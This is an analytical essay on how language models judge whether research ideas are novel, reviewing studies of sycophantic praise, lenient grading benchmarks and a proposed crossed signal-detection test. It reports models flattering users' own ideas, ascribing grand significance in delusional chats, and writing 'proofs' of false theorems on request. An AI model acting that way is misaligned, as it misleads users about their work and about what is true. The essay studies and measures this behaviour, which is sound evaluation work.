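The rate of excessive praise depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it in 41.9% of answers about moral reasoning but only 1.3% of answers about economics. GPT-5.4's rate on moral reasoning was 53.9%. Human annotators who judged a set of Claude's answers directly found a smaller but still large gap, 29.6% versus 3.8%.

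A typical novelty question is probably closer to the moral reasoning than to the economics questions, at least until somebody shows the model a precedent that matches the idea closely enough to leave little to interpret. Whether an exact precedent exists has a factual answer, as the economics questions did. But a capable model could work out the economics answers for itself, and it can't work out from the idea alone whether somebody posted it on a forum three years ago. Whether a new combination is novel enough to matter is closer to moral reasoning.

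Vennemeyer and colleagues broke praise down by what the models praised, grouping originality with sophistication, nuance and profundity under "insight". Praise for insight was the most common kind in all four models tested and made up most of the excess praise. It was excessive in 17% to 43% of answers. The models also barely adjusted praise to merit. Between the least and most deserving tenths of cases, warranted praise rose nearly 200-fold, while GPT-5.4's praise rose only about fourfold. If a chatbot calls most contributions insightful, a student learns very little from that praise.

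When Vennemeyer and colleagues added "What do you think?" to the user's message, the rate of excessive praise rose from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude. This seems at first to conflict with a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same content as a question, statement, belief or conviction. The study found almost no sycophancy in the answers to questions.

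The two results are compatible because "What do you think?" followed the user's own contribution, whereas AISI rephrased the content itself as a question. A bare "Has anyone used this method to find mislabelled data?" may well get a straight answer. A page describing "my new method" followed by "is it novel?" also ends with a question, but it looks more like the prompts that drew extra praise. AISI's finding is still the best reason to doubt that merely asking about novelty triggers flattery.

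### Agreeing when the model cannot check

If flattery sways models most when they are undecided, they should give in more often on problems that are too hard for them. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) provide a way to check this. They altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into 501 plausible but false statements and asked models to prove them. The best performer, GPT-5, produced a "proof" in 28.5% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 70.1%.

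Petrov and colleagues also gave each model the original problems. For the 318 that required a full proof, they compared how often the model "proved" the false version when it had solved the original and when it had not.

| Model | False "proofs" where it solved the original | False "proofs" where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.1% | 43.4% |
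| Grok-4 | 41.0% | 44.8% |

Nine of the eleven models gave in more often on problems they had failed to solve, by 12 to 28 percentage points. The other two, GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4, showed little difference.

Alternatively, a model that can't solve a problem may simply fail to detect that the altered version is false, whatever the user wants. Petrov and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by asking Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, to prove the opposite of each false statement, which it attempted in 97.7% of cases. But that mostly shows that the model argues for whichever side the prompt requests, and doesn't show that it could identify which side was true.

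A more persuasive result from the same study is that DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by about 34 percentage points when the prompt told it to check that the problem was correct before solving it. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so ignorance can't explain the errors that disappeared. Some of them may reflect obedience more than flattery, because "prove this" is an instruction, while "is my idea new?" is a question that can be answered "no".

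The competition problems also stop at undergraduate level, and the models are from 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a successor, BrokenArXiv, in which models are told to prove false versions of claims from recent research papers, with new ones added every month. This is closer to the situation of a researcher whose claim is at the limit of what the model can verify.

For novelty verdicts, this suggests that missing knowledge and flattery make each other worse. A model is probably least likely to call an idea new when it confidently recognises a match. If it half remembers something similar, or only suspects that the idea is old, it might tell a neutral questioner that it can't be sure and tell the student that the idea looks new.

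### How well the evidence carries over to novelty

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model judges the same idea more novel when it is presented as the user's own than when it is presented neutrally. Studies of novelty judging have varied other things, such as the wording of the question. Sternlicht and colleagues ask in one prompt which of two ideas conference reviewers judged novel and in another which one is novel, but neither idea belongs to the user. Schopf and Färber noticed that models give more arguments for their novelty scores than people do, "likely in an attempt to satisfy the user". Their explanation is a guess, because they did not vary who the user was or what the user wanted.

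Chatbots flatter users about new ideas in real conversations, though mostly in extreme cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Nine of the logs involved novel pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that their insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

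Moore and colleagues chose these people because something had gone wrong, and the study had no comparison group, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary researcher gets such an answer. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model. A theory can also be new and still be nonsense, in which case the chatbot is wrong about the theory's worth rather than its novelty.

The case that flattery raises novelty verdicts therefore rests on analogy, but the analogy is fairly strong evidence that the effect exists. People who ask whether an idea is novel are usually asking about their own, models have given kinder feedback on work that users say is theirs, and originality falls in the category that current models overpraise most.

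The evidence is much weaker on how large the effect is. With no user profile, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases, so we could infer little about one chatbot from even a precise figure for another. Remarks such as "I searched for a week and found nothing" further complicate the measurement because, as *BASIL* (2025) warns, they can be valid evidence. An experiment that crosses ownership with access to the prior work would have to leave out such remarks or include them in both framings.

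## Lenient grading when the papers are in view and no user is waiting

If missing knowledge and flattery explained every inflated verdict, a model given the relevant papers and with no user to please should judge novelty about as well as people do. RINoBench, a benchmark Schopf and Färber built for their study, comes close to testing this.

### 1,381 ideas with the papers supplied

The ideas come from papers submitted to the 2022 and 2023 editions of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. About three reviewers had scored each submission for novelty. Schopf and Färber kept only the submissions whose scores differed by at most one point, then averaged each submission's scores and converted the average to their five-point rubric. A language model then condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and a proposed approach. The roughly 25 abstracts supplied with each idea come from papers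 the submission cited.

The prompt asks the judge to compare the idea with these papers, score it from 1 to 5 and justify the score in a few sentences, without saying whose idea it is. This mostly removes flattery and missing prior work as causes of lenient grading, but not completely. The ideas are written in the first person, so the judge can tell that they have an author. Authors also choose what they cite, so the list may omit a damaging precedent. To reduce the risk of such omissions, Schopf and Färber had a language model check that the idea and the supplied abstracts supported every argument in the reviewers' justification, and dropped the ideas that failed.

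They tested seven models on 277 of the ideas. Reviewers had rated 15 of these "not novel", the lowest category, and no model identified any of them.

The main measure is macro-F1. Each category first gets its own score:

F1 = 2 × correct answers / (ideas that belong in the category + ideas the model puts there)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five categories, here on a scale from 0 to 100, so the 15 ideas in the lowest category count as much as the 87 in the middle one. GPT-5 scored highest, at 17.2.

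All seven models did worse than a program that picks a score at random, which would get an average F1 of 18.5 on the 100-point scale. The five categories contain 15, 60, 87, 81 and 34 ideas. The program would put about 277 / 5 = 55.4 ideas in each and get a fifth of every category right. For the lowest category, that means 3 correct answers and an F1 of 2 × 3 / (15 + 55.4), or 8.5. The same calculation gives 20.8, 24.4, 23.8 and 15.2 for the others, and the average of the five is 18.5.

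| Judge | Macro-F1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 18.5 | 8.5 | 20.8 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 15.2 |
| Always answering 3 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answering 4 | 9.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0 | 16.7 | 32.2 | 37.3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 45.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 0 | 3.0 | 48.3 | 24.3 | 0 |

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scores almost the same as a program that always answers 4. It seems to have called nearly every idea "novel", even with 25 abstracts of related work in view.

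GPT-5's low macro-F1 mainly reflects a failure to use the ends of the scale correctly, and doesn't show that the model learned nothing from the papers. If it had given a 1 to just three of the 15 ideas that deserved one, and to no others, its macro-F1 would have risen by almost 7 points, to well above random guessing.

Schopf and Färber also report an average distance of 0.93 to 1.04 points between the models' scores and the reviewers'. They take this as a sign that the models are imprecise rather than fundamentally wrong. But always answering 3 gives a smaller average distance, 0.86 points, so the result is weak evidence for their interpretation.

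The GPT-5.4 row comes from Schopf and colleagues, who later gave the same test to newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 scored between 15.1 and 17.1. None of them correctly gave a 1 or a 5 either.

### A pull to the middle

One idea was to use neural networks to learn Green's functions, a standard tool for solving differential equations. The reviewers said the approach was already known, and the idea got a 1. Claude Opus 4.5 also noted that the core components were "well-established in the literature", but it called the idea "a somewhat novel synthesis" and gave it a 3. Another idea linked disagreement among several trained models to how well they handle new data. The reviewers considered this highly novel, and it got a 5, while Opus gave it a 4 because the idea built on existing concepts.

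Of these two errors, only the first matters to the doctoral student whose method is already in a forum post.

The rubric may make that error easy, because a score of 3 covers new combinations and a judge can describe almost any old idea as a combination. The reviewers' scores also reflect more than precedent, since their forms asked about novelty and significance together.

Schopf and Färber guess that models argue at length to satisfy the user, but they did not test this, and some of their figures fit it poorly. For each argument the reviewers gave about what was already known, OpenAI's o3 added about 1.4 more that the papers supported. For each argument about what was new, it added only about 0.7. If the guess were right, o3 would presumably have added more arguments about what was new. Llama-3.1-8B did show that pattern, adding 1.1 about what was new and 0.6 about what was already known,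 so models differ.

The same clustering appears outside machine learning. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had language models propose hypotheses based on problems taken from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They collected 25,139 sets of ratings from the preprints' authors, who scored the hypotheses from 1 to 9. The authors rated weak ideas harshly, while three AI judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Explicitly encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

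Two of the judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than those in the authors' own papers, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges saw only a summary of the problem and its context, so missing knowledge could have contributed. Bao and colleagues call the judges' reluctance to reject ideas a kind of sycophancy, but "lenient grading" fits better here because no user had a stake in the answers.

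The answer format makes a large difference. Sternlicht and colleagues asked six judges for a yes-or-no verdict on clear cases from ICLR 2026. The novel ideas came from accepted papers rated in the top tenth of their area, whose originality no reviewer disputed. The non-novel ideas came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth, whose originality no reviewer affirmed. Without any related papers, the judges reached a macro-F1 of 60.7 to 80.5, where random guessing would get at most about 50. GPT-5.4 scored 66.6 on this test, compared with 15.1 on RINoBench. Clear cases are easier to judge, but a yes-or-no question also removes the option of giving a middle score.

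The results depend on the prompt's wording. Removing the standard prompt's warning against trivial contributions raised GPT-5.4's score by 10 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. The same warning can evidently correct one model's leniency and make another too strict.

In *Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues compared models' novelty assessments with 1,684 peer reviews from a language-processing conference. General-purpose models tended to be too positive, while specialised ones could be too critical.

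The strongest sign of improvement comes from *InsightPro* (2026), in which three experts scored 72 machine-generated ideas on six qualities, including novelty. The scores of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59 on average, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. The newest judges may well rank ideas about as reliably as people do. But correlation doesn't measure the overall level of the scores, so a judge that rated every idea two points too high could correlate perfectly with the experts and still mislead somebody asking about a single idea.

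### Whether the model knows more than its score suggests

To explain why models' novelty scores cluster near the middle, Schopf and colleagues argue that a model often judges an idea's novelty more accurately while reasoning, then defaults to a safe middle score when it answers. Their method, Think-Probe-Respond, tries to recover the earlier judgment in three steps.

1. The model receives the idea, the related papers and a description of each novelty category, without the numbers 1 to 5, and reasons about which description fits.
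2. When the reasoning ends, a program copies the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. A simple classifier (logistic regression) predicts the category from that list.
3. The program adds the description of the predicted category to the model's text. The model then continues from there and writes a justification to match.

The classifier learns from the 1,104 RINoBench ideas set aside for training and their novelty labels, while the model itself doesn't change. The method needs access to the model's internal state, so Schopf and colleagues tried it on nine open models, and a user of ChatGPT or Claude couldn't apply it.

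The method beat the best rival for each model by 22.3% on average, or roughly four points of macro-F1. The rivals included several prompts and a version of each model retrained on the same labels. Some models also began to get the extreme categories right. Google's Gemma-3-27B scored 18.2 on the lowest category and 25.4 on the highest, but Alibaba's three Qwen3 models still got none of the "not novel" ideas right.

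The final scores are low, however, ranging from 20.0 to 25.2. The right baseline is also higher here than for the prompted models, because the classifier is trained on the labels and can learn how common each category is. A program that guessed at random in those proportions, answering 3 for 31% of ideas and so on, would get an F1 for each category equal to that category's share of the ideas. The five shares add up to 100, so the average F1 would be 20. The weakest of the nine models did no better than this, and the strongest scored about five points higher.

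Schopf and colleagues also trained classifiers on the internal state at other moments. They conclude that the judgment takes shape gradually and is clearest when the reasoning ends. The averages over the nine models don't look gradual:

| Moment in the reasoning | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 |
| One quarter | 18.8 |
| Halfway | 18.9 |
| Three quarters | 19.0 |
| End | 22.3 |

The classifier does no better than guessing from the proportions at the start, slightly worse in the middle, and about two points better at the end. Schopf and colleagues used scores from the same 277 test ideas both to justify reading the state at the end and to report their results, so some of the advantage could be luck.

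The other support for their claim is that the models' justifications contain most of the reviewers' arguments. GPT-5.4 covered about 76% of the points about known aspects and 68% of those about new ones. But a justification that lists every overlap and every difference will include the reviewers' reasons whether they judged the work novel or not. A model can write such a list without identifying which overlap is decisive, as seems to have happened in the Green's function verdict.

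So the internal state at the end of the reasoning probably holds some information that the stated score loses. It is much less clear whether that information amounts to a hidden, accurate belief. A comparison with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text of the idea and the abstracts would help, but Schopf and colleagues don't report one. If that classifier did as well, the improvement would come from the labels and not from anything the model had worked out.

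### Questions that sound like research gaps

Leniency can also depend on how an idea is phrased. Sinhahajari and colleagues studied this with research questions, which are easier to compare than full ideas because nobody has to assess a method. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed each question from the finished paper and the gaps it identified in earlier work. Other models then read the earlier work and wrote five new questions.

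Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 on how original they were, how non-obvious they were, and whether they addressed a gap. The judges could see the earlier papers and had to compare the questions only with those, so they didn't need to recall other work.

For 50 sets of papers, two experts used the judges' rubric to decide which question was less obvious, the real paper's or the best of GPT-5.5's five. They didn't know which was which.

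| Evaluator | Preferred the real paper's question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

One set was based on the paper about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. GPT-5.5's question was what changes AlphaZero would need to learn strong shogi under the entering-king rule, which covers games where a king reaches the far side of the board. The real paper's question was how to use AlphaZero's kind of search to give a language model feedback on each step of its reasoning. Both experts found the real paper's question less obvious, but both judges chose the shogi question.

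The experts' explanation is that many of the generated questions imitate the form of a research gap. They ask, in precise technical terms, about a rule, setting or measurement that the earlier paper left out. These questions sound new but are often small variations on the paper. Sinhahajari and colleagues suspect that the judges reward this wording.

The prompts may have encouraged the judges' leniency. The prompt for writing questions told the models to find gaps and ask questions that would close them, and the prompt for judging stated that a question is more novel if it engages a gap. Both judges gave GPT-5.5's best questions an average of 2.98 out of 3 for addressing a gap, while the real papers' questions averaged 1.98. Using the best of five questions also gives GPT-5.5 an advantage, but that can't explain why the experts and the judges disagreed about the same pairs.

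In a follow-up, Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges how closely each question was tied to the earlier paper. This time the judges favoured the real papers' questions, rating them as less closely tied in 82% and 90% of the 50 pairs. The judges could apparently detect narrowness when asked, but did not count it against a question's novelty.

Sinhahajari and colleagues also report a strong correlation between these ratings and the experts' choices, because a judge and an expert picked the same question in up to 76% of pairs. But both usually picked the real paper's question, so they would often agree even if their choices were unrelated. For the first expert, chance would produce agreement of about 65% with one judge and 71% with the other, and the actual figures were 72% and 76%. For the second expert, chance would produce about 47% and 53%, and the actual figures were slightly lower,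 at 46% and 50%. The experts may well dislike narrow questions, but these numbers are weak evidence that they do.

Changing the writing prompt gives better evidence about the judges. Sinhahajari and colleagues removed the instructions that questions be specific, answerable and based on a listed gap, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write new ones. On a scale from 0 to 3, the rating for how closely the questions were tied to the source fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the real papers' questions. Gemini, as the judge, then scored these broader questions lower on originality (1.90, down from 2.39) and non-obviousness (1.46, down from 1.81).

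The score for addressing a gap barely changed, from 2.96 to 2.95. If the judge were impressed only by questions that sound as if they address a gap, the other two scores should not have fallen. Narrow technical detail may be the larger influence, although the new prompt could have changed the questions in other ways. Similarly, our student's method might look newer to a judge if it were described with a specific dataset, noise level and error measure, even if a forum post had already described the same method in plain words.

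## Telling the causes apart with a crossed test

Missing knowledge, flattery and lenient grading explain a single inflated verdict about equally well. A tester can learn more by giving the same assistant many ideas, changing one feature of the prompt at a time, and counting how often the verdict changes. The features to change are whose idea it appears to be and whether the prompt includes the closest earlier paper. A crossed test uses every combination of the two.

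Crossing the features takes more work than varying them separately, but it can show that a framing is harmless with one kind of evidence and seriously misleading with another. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a language model summaries of study results to interpret. They crossed four kinds of result with four sets of instructions and collected 30 reports for each combination. When the instructions demanded brutal criticism, 97% of the reports wrongly cast doubt on a genuine effect. When a confound explained the apparent effect, the same instructions produced no factual errors, although 83% of the reports were harsh in tone. An evaluator who had tested only the confounded data would have concluded that harsh instructions affect only tone.

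### Collecting the ideas

The test needs a set of published ideas and a set of new ones. For the published set, the evaluator can take real papers and have a model reword each as a proposal. Each idea then exactly matches a paper whose title the evaluator knows. A different model from the one under test should do the rewording, because the tested model might recognise its own phrasing.

New ideas are harder to find, because "new" can only mean that experts looked for a precedent and found none. Peer reviews are one source. Sternlicht and colleagues had a language model extract the passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a submission's originality, and a human expert agreed with the model in 94% of 50 samples. Submissions whose originality reviewers disputed don't belong in the published set, because a reviewer can find an idea unoriginal without knowing of an exact precedent.

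Even the most novel ideas in the benchmark by Schopf and Färber have since become public, so an assistant that recognises one and answers "not new" is right. The new set therefore has to postdate the model's training cutoff, as it did for all six judges that Sternlicht and colleagues tested. The ideas in that study date from 2025, so testing a current assistant requires more recent papers or unpublished ideas from colleagues.

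The two sets should match in field, length and format, or the assistant could tell them apart by style. Sternlicht and colleagues also removed experimental results from the abstracts, since an untested idea has none.

### Four conditions

Each idea goes to the assistant four times, each time in a new conversation with stored profiles and web search switched off. The neutral framing introduces the idea as "the following idea" and the user-owned framing as "my idea". Each framing appears once with the closest earlier paper and once without it.

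New ideas also need a paper, because if only the published ideas came with one, the assistant could score perfectly by answering "not new" whenever it saw a paper. Each new idea comes with the most similar paper the experts could find, which by definition doesn't contain the idea.

| Comparison, for published ideas | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Neutral framing, without and with the paper | Missing knowledge |
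| With the paper, neutral and user-owned framing | Flattery when the evidence is in view |
| Without the paper, neutral and user-owned framing | Flattery when the model relies on memory |
| "New" verdicts that remain with the paper and neutral framing | Failed recognition or lenient grading |

The new ideas expose an assistant that says "not new" to everything, which would look perfect on published ideas alone.

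If presenting an idea as the user's own changes a model's verdict from "not new" to "new", the verdict becomes wrong for a published idea and right for a new one. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) criticize studies for the same reason when they report a single rate at which models change their answers to match the user. They tested 14 models on factual questions with both correct and incorrect user opinions, and separately counted cases where a model gave up a right answer and cases where it corrected a wrong one.

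### Sensitivity and criterion

Fingerprint examiners face a similar task when they decide whether two prints come from the same finger. According to *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, experts in one such task answered "different" more often than "same", while novices did the reverse. An examiner's sensitivity is how well they can tell matching prints from non-matching ones. Their criterion is how much similarity they require before answering "same", so two examiners with equal sensitivity can make very different mistakes if their criteria differ.

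Language models show the same split. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied whether models act at the right times, for instance by calling a software tool. On one benchmark, Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had almost identical accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, and Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have, so the two models needed opposite corrections.

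For novelty verdicts, let H be the share of published ideas that the assistant calls "not new" and F the share of new ideas that it calls "not new". The standard formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero if the assistant says "not new" equally often for both sets, and it grows as the two shares move apart. The criterion, c, is positive if the assistant is reluctant to say "not new" and negative if it says so readily.

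The formulas assume that each idea gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is old. This amount follows one bell curve for published ideas and another, centred lower, for new ones. The judge answers "not new" when the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′, and the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those centres is c.

A model can have a low hit rate and still be sensitive to the difference it is being tested on. In pilot work by Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether German chat messages, some of them its own, came from a person or an AI. It labelled at most 14% of its own messages as AI. But its confidence ratings ranked a random AI message above a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, where guessing would give 50%. It could partly tell the messages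 apart, but its threshold for labelling one as AI was far too high.

### An example with 200 ideas

Suppose an evaluator tests an assistant on 100 published ideas and 100 new ones. The results below are invented, and the numbers in brackets are standard errors.

| Condition | Published ideas called "not new" | New ideas called "not new" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no paper | 40% | 20% | 0.59 (0.19) | 0.55 (0.10) |
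| User-owned, no paper | 28% | 12% | 0.59 (0.21) | 0.88 (0.11) |
| Neutral, paper | 85% | 20% | 1.88 (0.21) | −0.10 (0.10) |
| User-owned, paper | 65% | 8% | 1.79 (0.22) | 0.51 (0.11) |

In the first row, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84. d′ is their difference, 0.59, and c is half their sum with the sign reversed, 0.55.

Supplying the earlier paper raises d′ by about 1.24 on average, so this assistant's main weakness is that it lacks knowledge of the earlier work or fails to retrieve it. Presenting the idea as the user's own barely affects d′ but raises c by 0.33 without the paper and by 0.61 with it, so the assistant needs more evidence to tell users that their own idea is old. Even with the paper and a neutral framing, it calls 15% of the published ideas new, and neither missing knowledge nor flattery explains these errors.

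Overall accuracy would hide much of this. Without the paper, the assistant correctly judges 40% of published ideas and 80% of new ones under the neutral framing, for an accuracy of 60%. Under the user-owned framing, it correctly judges 28% and 88%, for an accuracy of 58%. Accuracy falls by only two points, but the chance that the assistant calls a published idea new rises from 60% to 72%.

The formulas break down at 0% and 100%, where z is infinite, and a good assistant with the paper in view could well reach 100%. A common fix, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* uses for human observers, is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts ("not new" and "new" answers for each set). An assistant that always says "not new" then gets 100.5 out of 101 for both sets. It no longer looks perfect, because its d′ is 0 and its c is −2.58.

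### Why d′ comes first

Missing papers raise c, as flattery does, so a high c alone does not establish flattery. In the example, removing the paper under the neutral framing raises c from −0.10 to 0.55, although nobody has a stake in the answer. This increase is about as large as the biggest shift ownership causes.

The reason is that c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two bell curves, and the midpoint moves. Let k be the distance of the threshold from the centre of the curve for new ideas. Then

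c = k − d′ / 2

The assistant calls 20% of new ideas "not new" with or without the paper, so the threshold k stays at 0.84. But d′ falls from 1.88 to 0.59 because the published ideas look more like new ones, and that alone raises c by half of the fall, or 0.65.

The evaluator should first check whether d′ differs between the two conditions. If it doesn't, a change in c reflects how readily the assistant says "not new". If it does, the evaluator should look at the verdicts on new ideas. New ideas have no precedent for the assistant to miss, so a drop in "not new" verdicts from 20% to 12% when the ideas are presented as the user's own is hard to explain except by the framing.

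When d′ is very low, c is also nearly useless as a diagnosis. Dong and colleagues found twelve models that could barely tell when a tool was warranted, and those models' rates of answering "yes" covered almost the whole possible range. A reluctant answer from such a model reflects its general tendency to answer that way more than a judgment about the case.

This reading has two limits. The first is that a shift in c doesn't show where in the model's processing the change happens. Psychologists have argued over the same ambiguity in studies of belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning* points out that believable arguments may seem stronger, or people may demand less of them, and the usual data fit both accounts equally well. Ownership could likewise raise the model's estimate of every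 idea's originality, or leave those estimates unchanged and raise the threshold. The difference has no practical importance for the doctoral student, whose old idea gets called new either way, but it matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem.

The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, but published ideas probably vary more, because they range from textbook techniques to obscure theses. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* found that d′ overstated performance in 11 sets of data on human vision, by 36% on average compared with a measure that allows for unequal widths. The overstatement was larger for people with stricter criteria. Ownership makes the criterion stricter, so it could slightly lower an assistant's sensitivity without the drop appearing in d′. If the evaluator also asks for a probability from 0 to 100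 with each verdict, they can compare how well the assistant ranks the ideas regardless of its threshold.

### How many ideas the test needs

The standard errors in the example come from an approximation. For a share p based on n ideas, the variance of z(p) is roughly

p × (1 − p) / (n × h²)

where h is the height of the bell curve at z(p). In the first row this gives 0.016 for the published ideas and 0.020 for the new ones. The square root of their sum is 0.19, the standard error of d′, and the standard error of c is half that.

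Estimates of d′ become less precise as the criterion moves away from neutral. Schwarz (2021), in *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance*, compares two results from 28 trials with almost the same d′, about 1.1. The standard error is 0.50 with a neutral criterion and 0.61 with a lax one, so only the first result would count as better than chance. Because the approximation becomes unreliable for samples this small, Schwarz recommends an exact method related to Fisher's test.

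A hundred ideas of each kind are more than enough to answer the two main questions. Ownership raises c by 0.47 on average, with a standard error of 0.10, and the paper raises d′ by 1.24, with a standard error of 0.21.

It is much harder to establish whether flattery gets stronger when the paper is in view. That would be an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the other. In the example, ownership raises c by 0.28 more with the paper than without it, but the standard error is 0.21, so the true difference could easily be zero. This standard error is twice that of the average effect because averaging two differences halves their combined error, while subtracting them doesn't. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) quotes the same warning from the literature on medical trials, where the variance of an interaction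 between two treatments is four times that of either treatment's separate effect.

Interactions also tend to be smaller than main effects. Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) combines the two problems. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect and its standard error is twice as large, the evaluator needs 4² = 16 times as much data for the same chance of detecting it. An 80% chance of detection requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Applied to the example, this gives the following numbers:

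| Effect | Size | Standard error with 100 ideas of each kind | Ideas of each kind for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on d′ | 1.24 | 0.21 | about 22 |
| Ownership on c | 0.47 | 0.10 | about 40 |
| Interaction of the two on c | 0.28 | 0.21 | about 450 |

The first two numbers are too small to trust the approximation fully, so 50 would be a safer minimum. With only 100 ideas of each kind, an evaluator has about a one in four chance of detecting the interaction. Evaluators who do detect it will, on average, report an effect nearly twice its real size, because only overestimates reach significance.

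Very large interactions can be detected with fewer reports. Balani and Panda needed only 30 per combination because harsh instructions changed almost every report on one kind of data and none on another.

Even with a precise estimate, whether the paper makes flattery better or worse can depend on whether the evaluator measures the number or the proportion of correct verdicts lost. Ownership removes 12 of the 40 correct "not new" verdicts without the paper and 20 of the 85 with it, which is more verdicts but a smaller proportion (24% instead of 30%). An evaluator who plans to make either claim should choose the scale before seeing the results.

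All these figures treat the four conditions as independent, although the same ideas appear in each. This usually overstates the error when comparing conditions. A better method is to draw 100 ideas at random from each set, allowing repeats and keeping each idea's four verdicts together, and then recalculate every figure. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a spread of results from which to read the standard errors. Asking about one idea 50 times makes the verdict on that idea more stable, but it still counts as one idea. Laubrock likewise treats each human text and all the AI texts derived from it as a single unit.

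### Checking what the model knew

The comparison with and without the paper shows that knowledge was missing, but not whether the model had never learned the paper or had failed to connect it with the idea. Three more checks, all run with search off, help distinguish these two cases.

One way to tell the causes apart is to ask the assistant for the closest precedent before asking for its verdict. If it names the right paper and then calls the idea new, it had the relevant knowledge. The evaluator has to confirm that the paper exists and contains the idea, because models sometimes invent references. Naming a precedent may also change the verdict that follows, so this should be a separate run that doesn't replace the verdicts in the main test.

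Running this check under both framings helps show when flattery takes effect, which the verdicts alone can't reveal. If the assistant names the right paper equally often in both but is less willing to say "not new" to the owner, flattery acts after the assistant has recalled the paper. If it names the right paper less often for the owner, flattery has already affected recall.

In the recognition check, the evaluator asks the assistant about the earlier paper by title, in a new conversation that doesn't mention the idea. A correct description of the method is some evidence that the assistant knows the paper, but it can often guess the method from a title like "Detecting Mislabelled Examples from Training Loss". The evaluator should therefore score only details that the title doesn't reveal, and estimate how often guessing works by asking about papers published after the training cutoff.

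Suppose that the assistant describes a share P of the older papers correctly and a share g of the papers it can't have seen. The share it has really learned is then about

(P − g) / (1 − g)

If P is 70% and g is 25%, the assistant has learned about 60% of the older papers.

The cutoff check splits the published ideas by date. Suppose that half of the 100 precedents appeared before the model's cutoff and half after it, and that the 40% in the first row of the example is the average of 56% for the older half and 24% for the newer half. The 24% is close to the 20% for new ideas because ideas published after the cutoff are effectively new to the model. The 32-point gap between the halves, with a standard error of about 9 points, is roughly what memory contributes.

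The two checks together show where the assistant loses correct answers. If it connected every paper it had learned (60% of the older half) with the matching idea, and said "not new" to a fifth of the rest, it would give that answer for about 68% of the older half (60 + 0.2 × 40), but it does so for 56%. The 12-point gap comes from papers it had apparently learned but either didn't connect with the reworded idea or connected but graded leniently.

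Once the paper is in the prompt, the gap between the halves should mostly close. If it doesn't, the newer ideas may be harder to match, perhaps because the field has changed. Cutoffs are also blurry because a paper may have circulated as a preprint months before its official date, so it is safer to leave out anything published within a few months before or after the cutoff.

### Wording, order and "a friend's idea"

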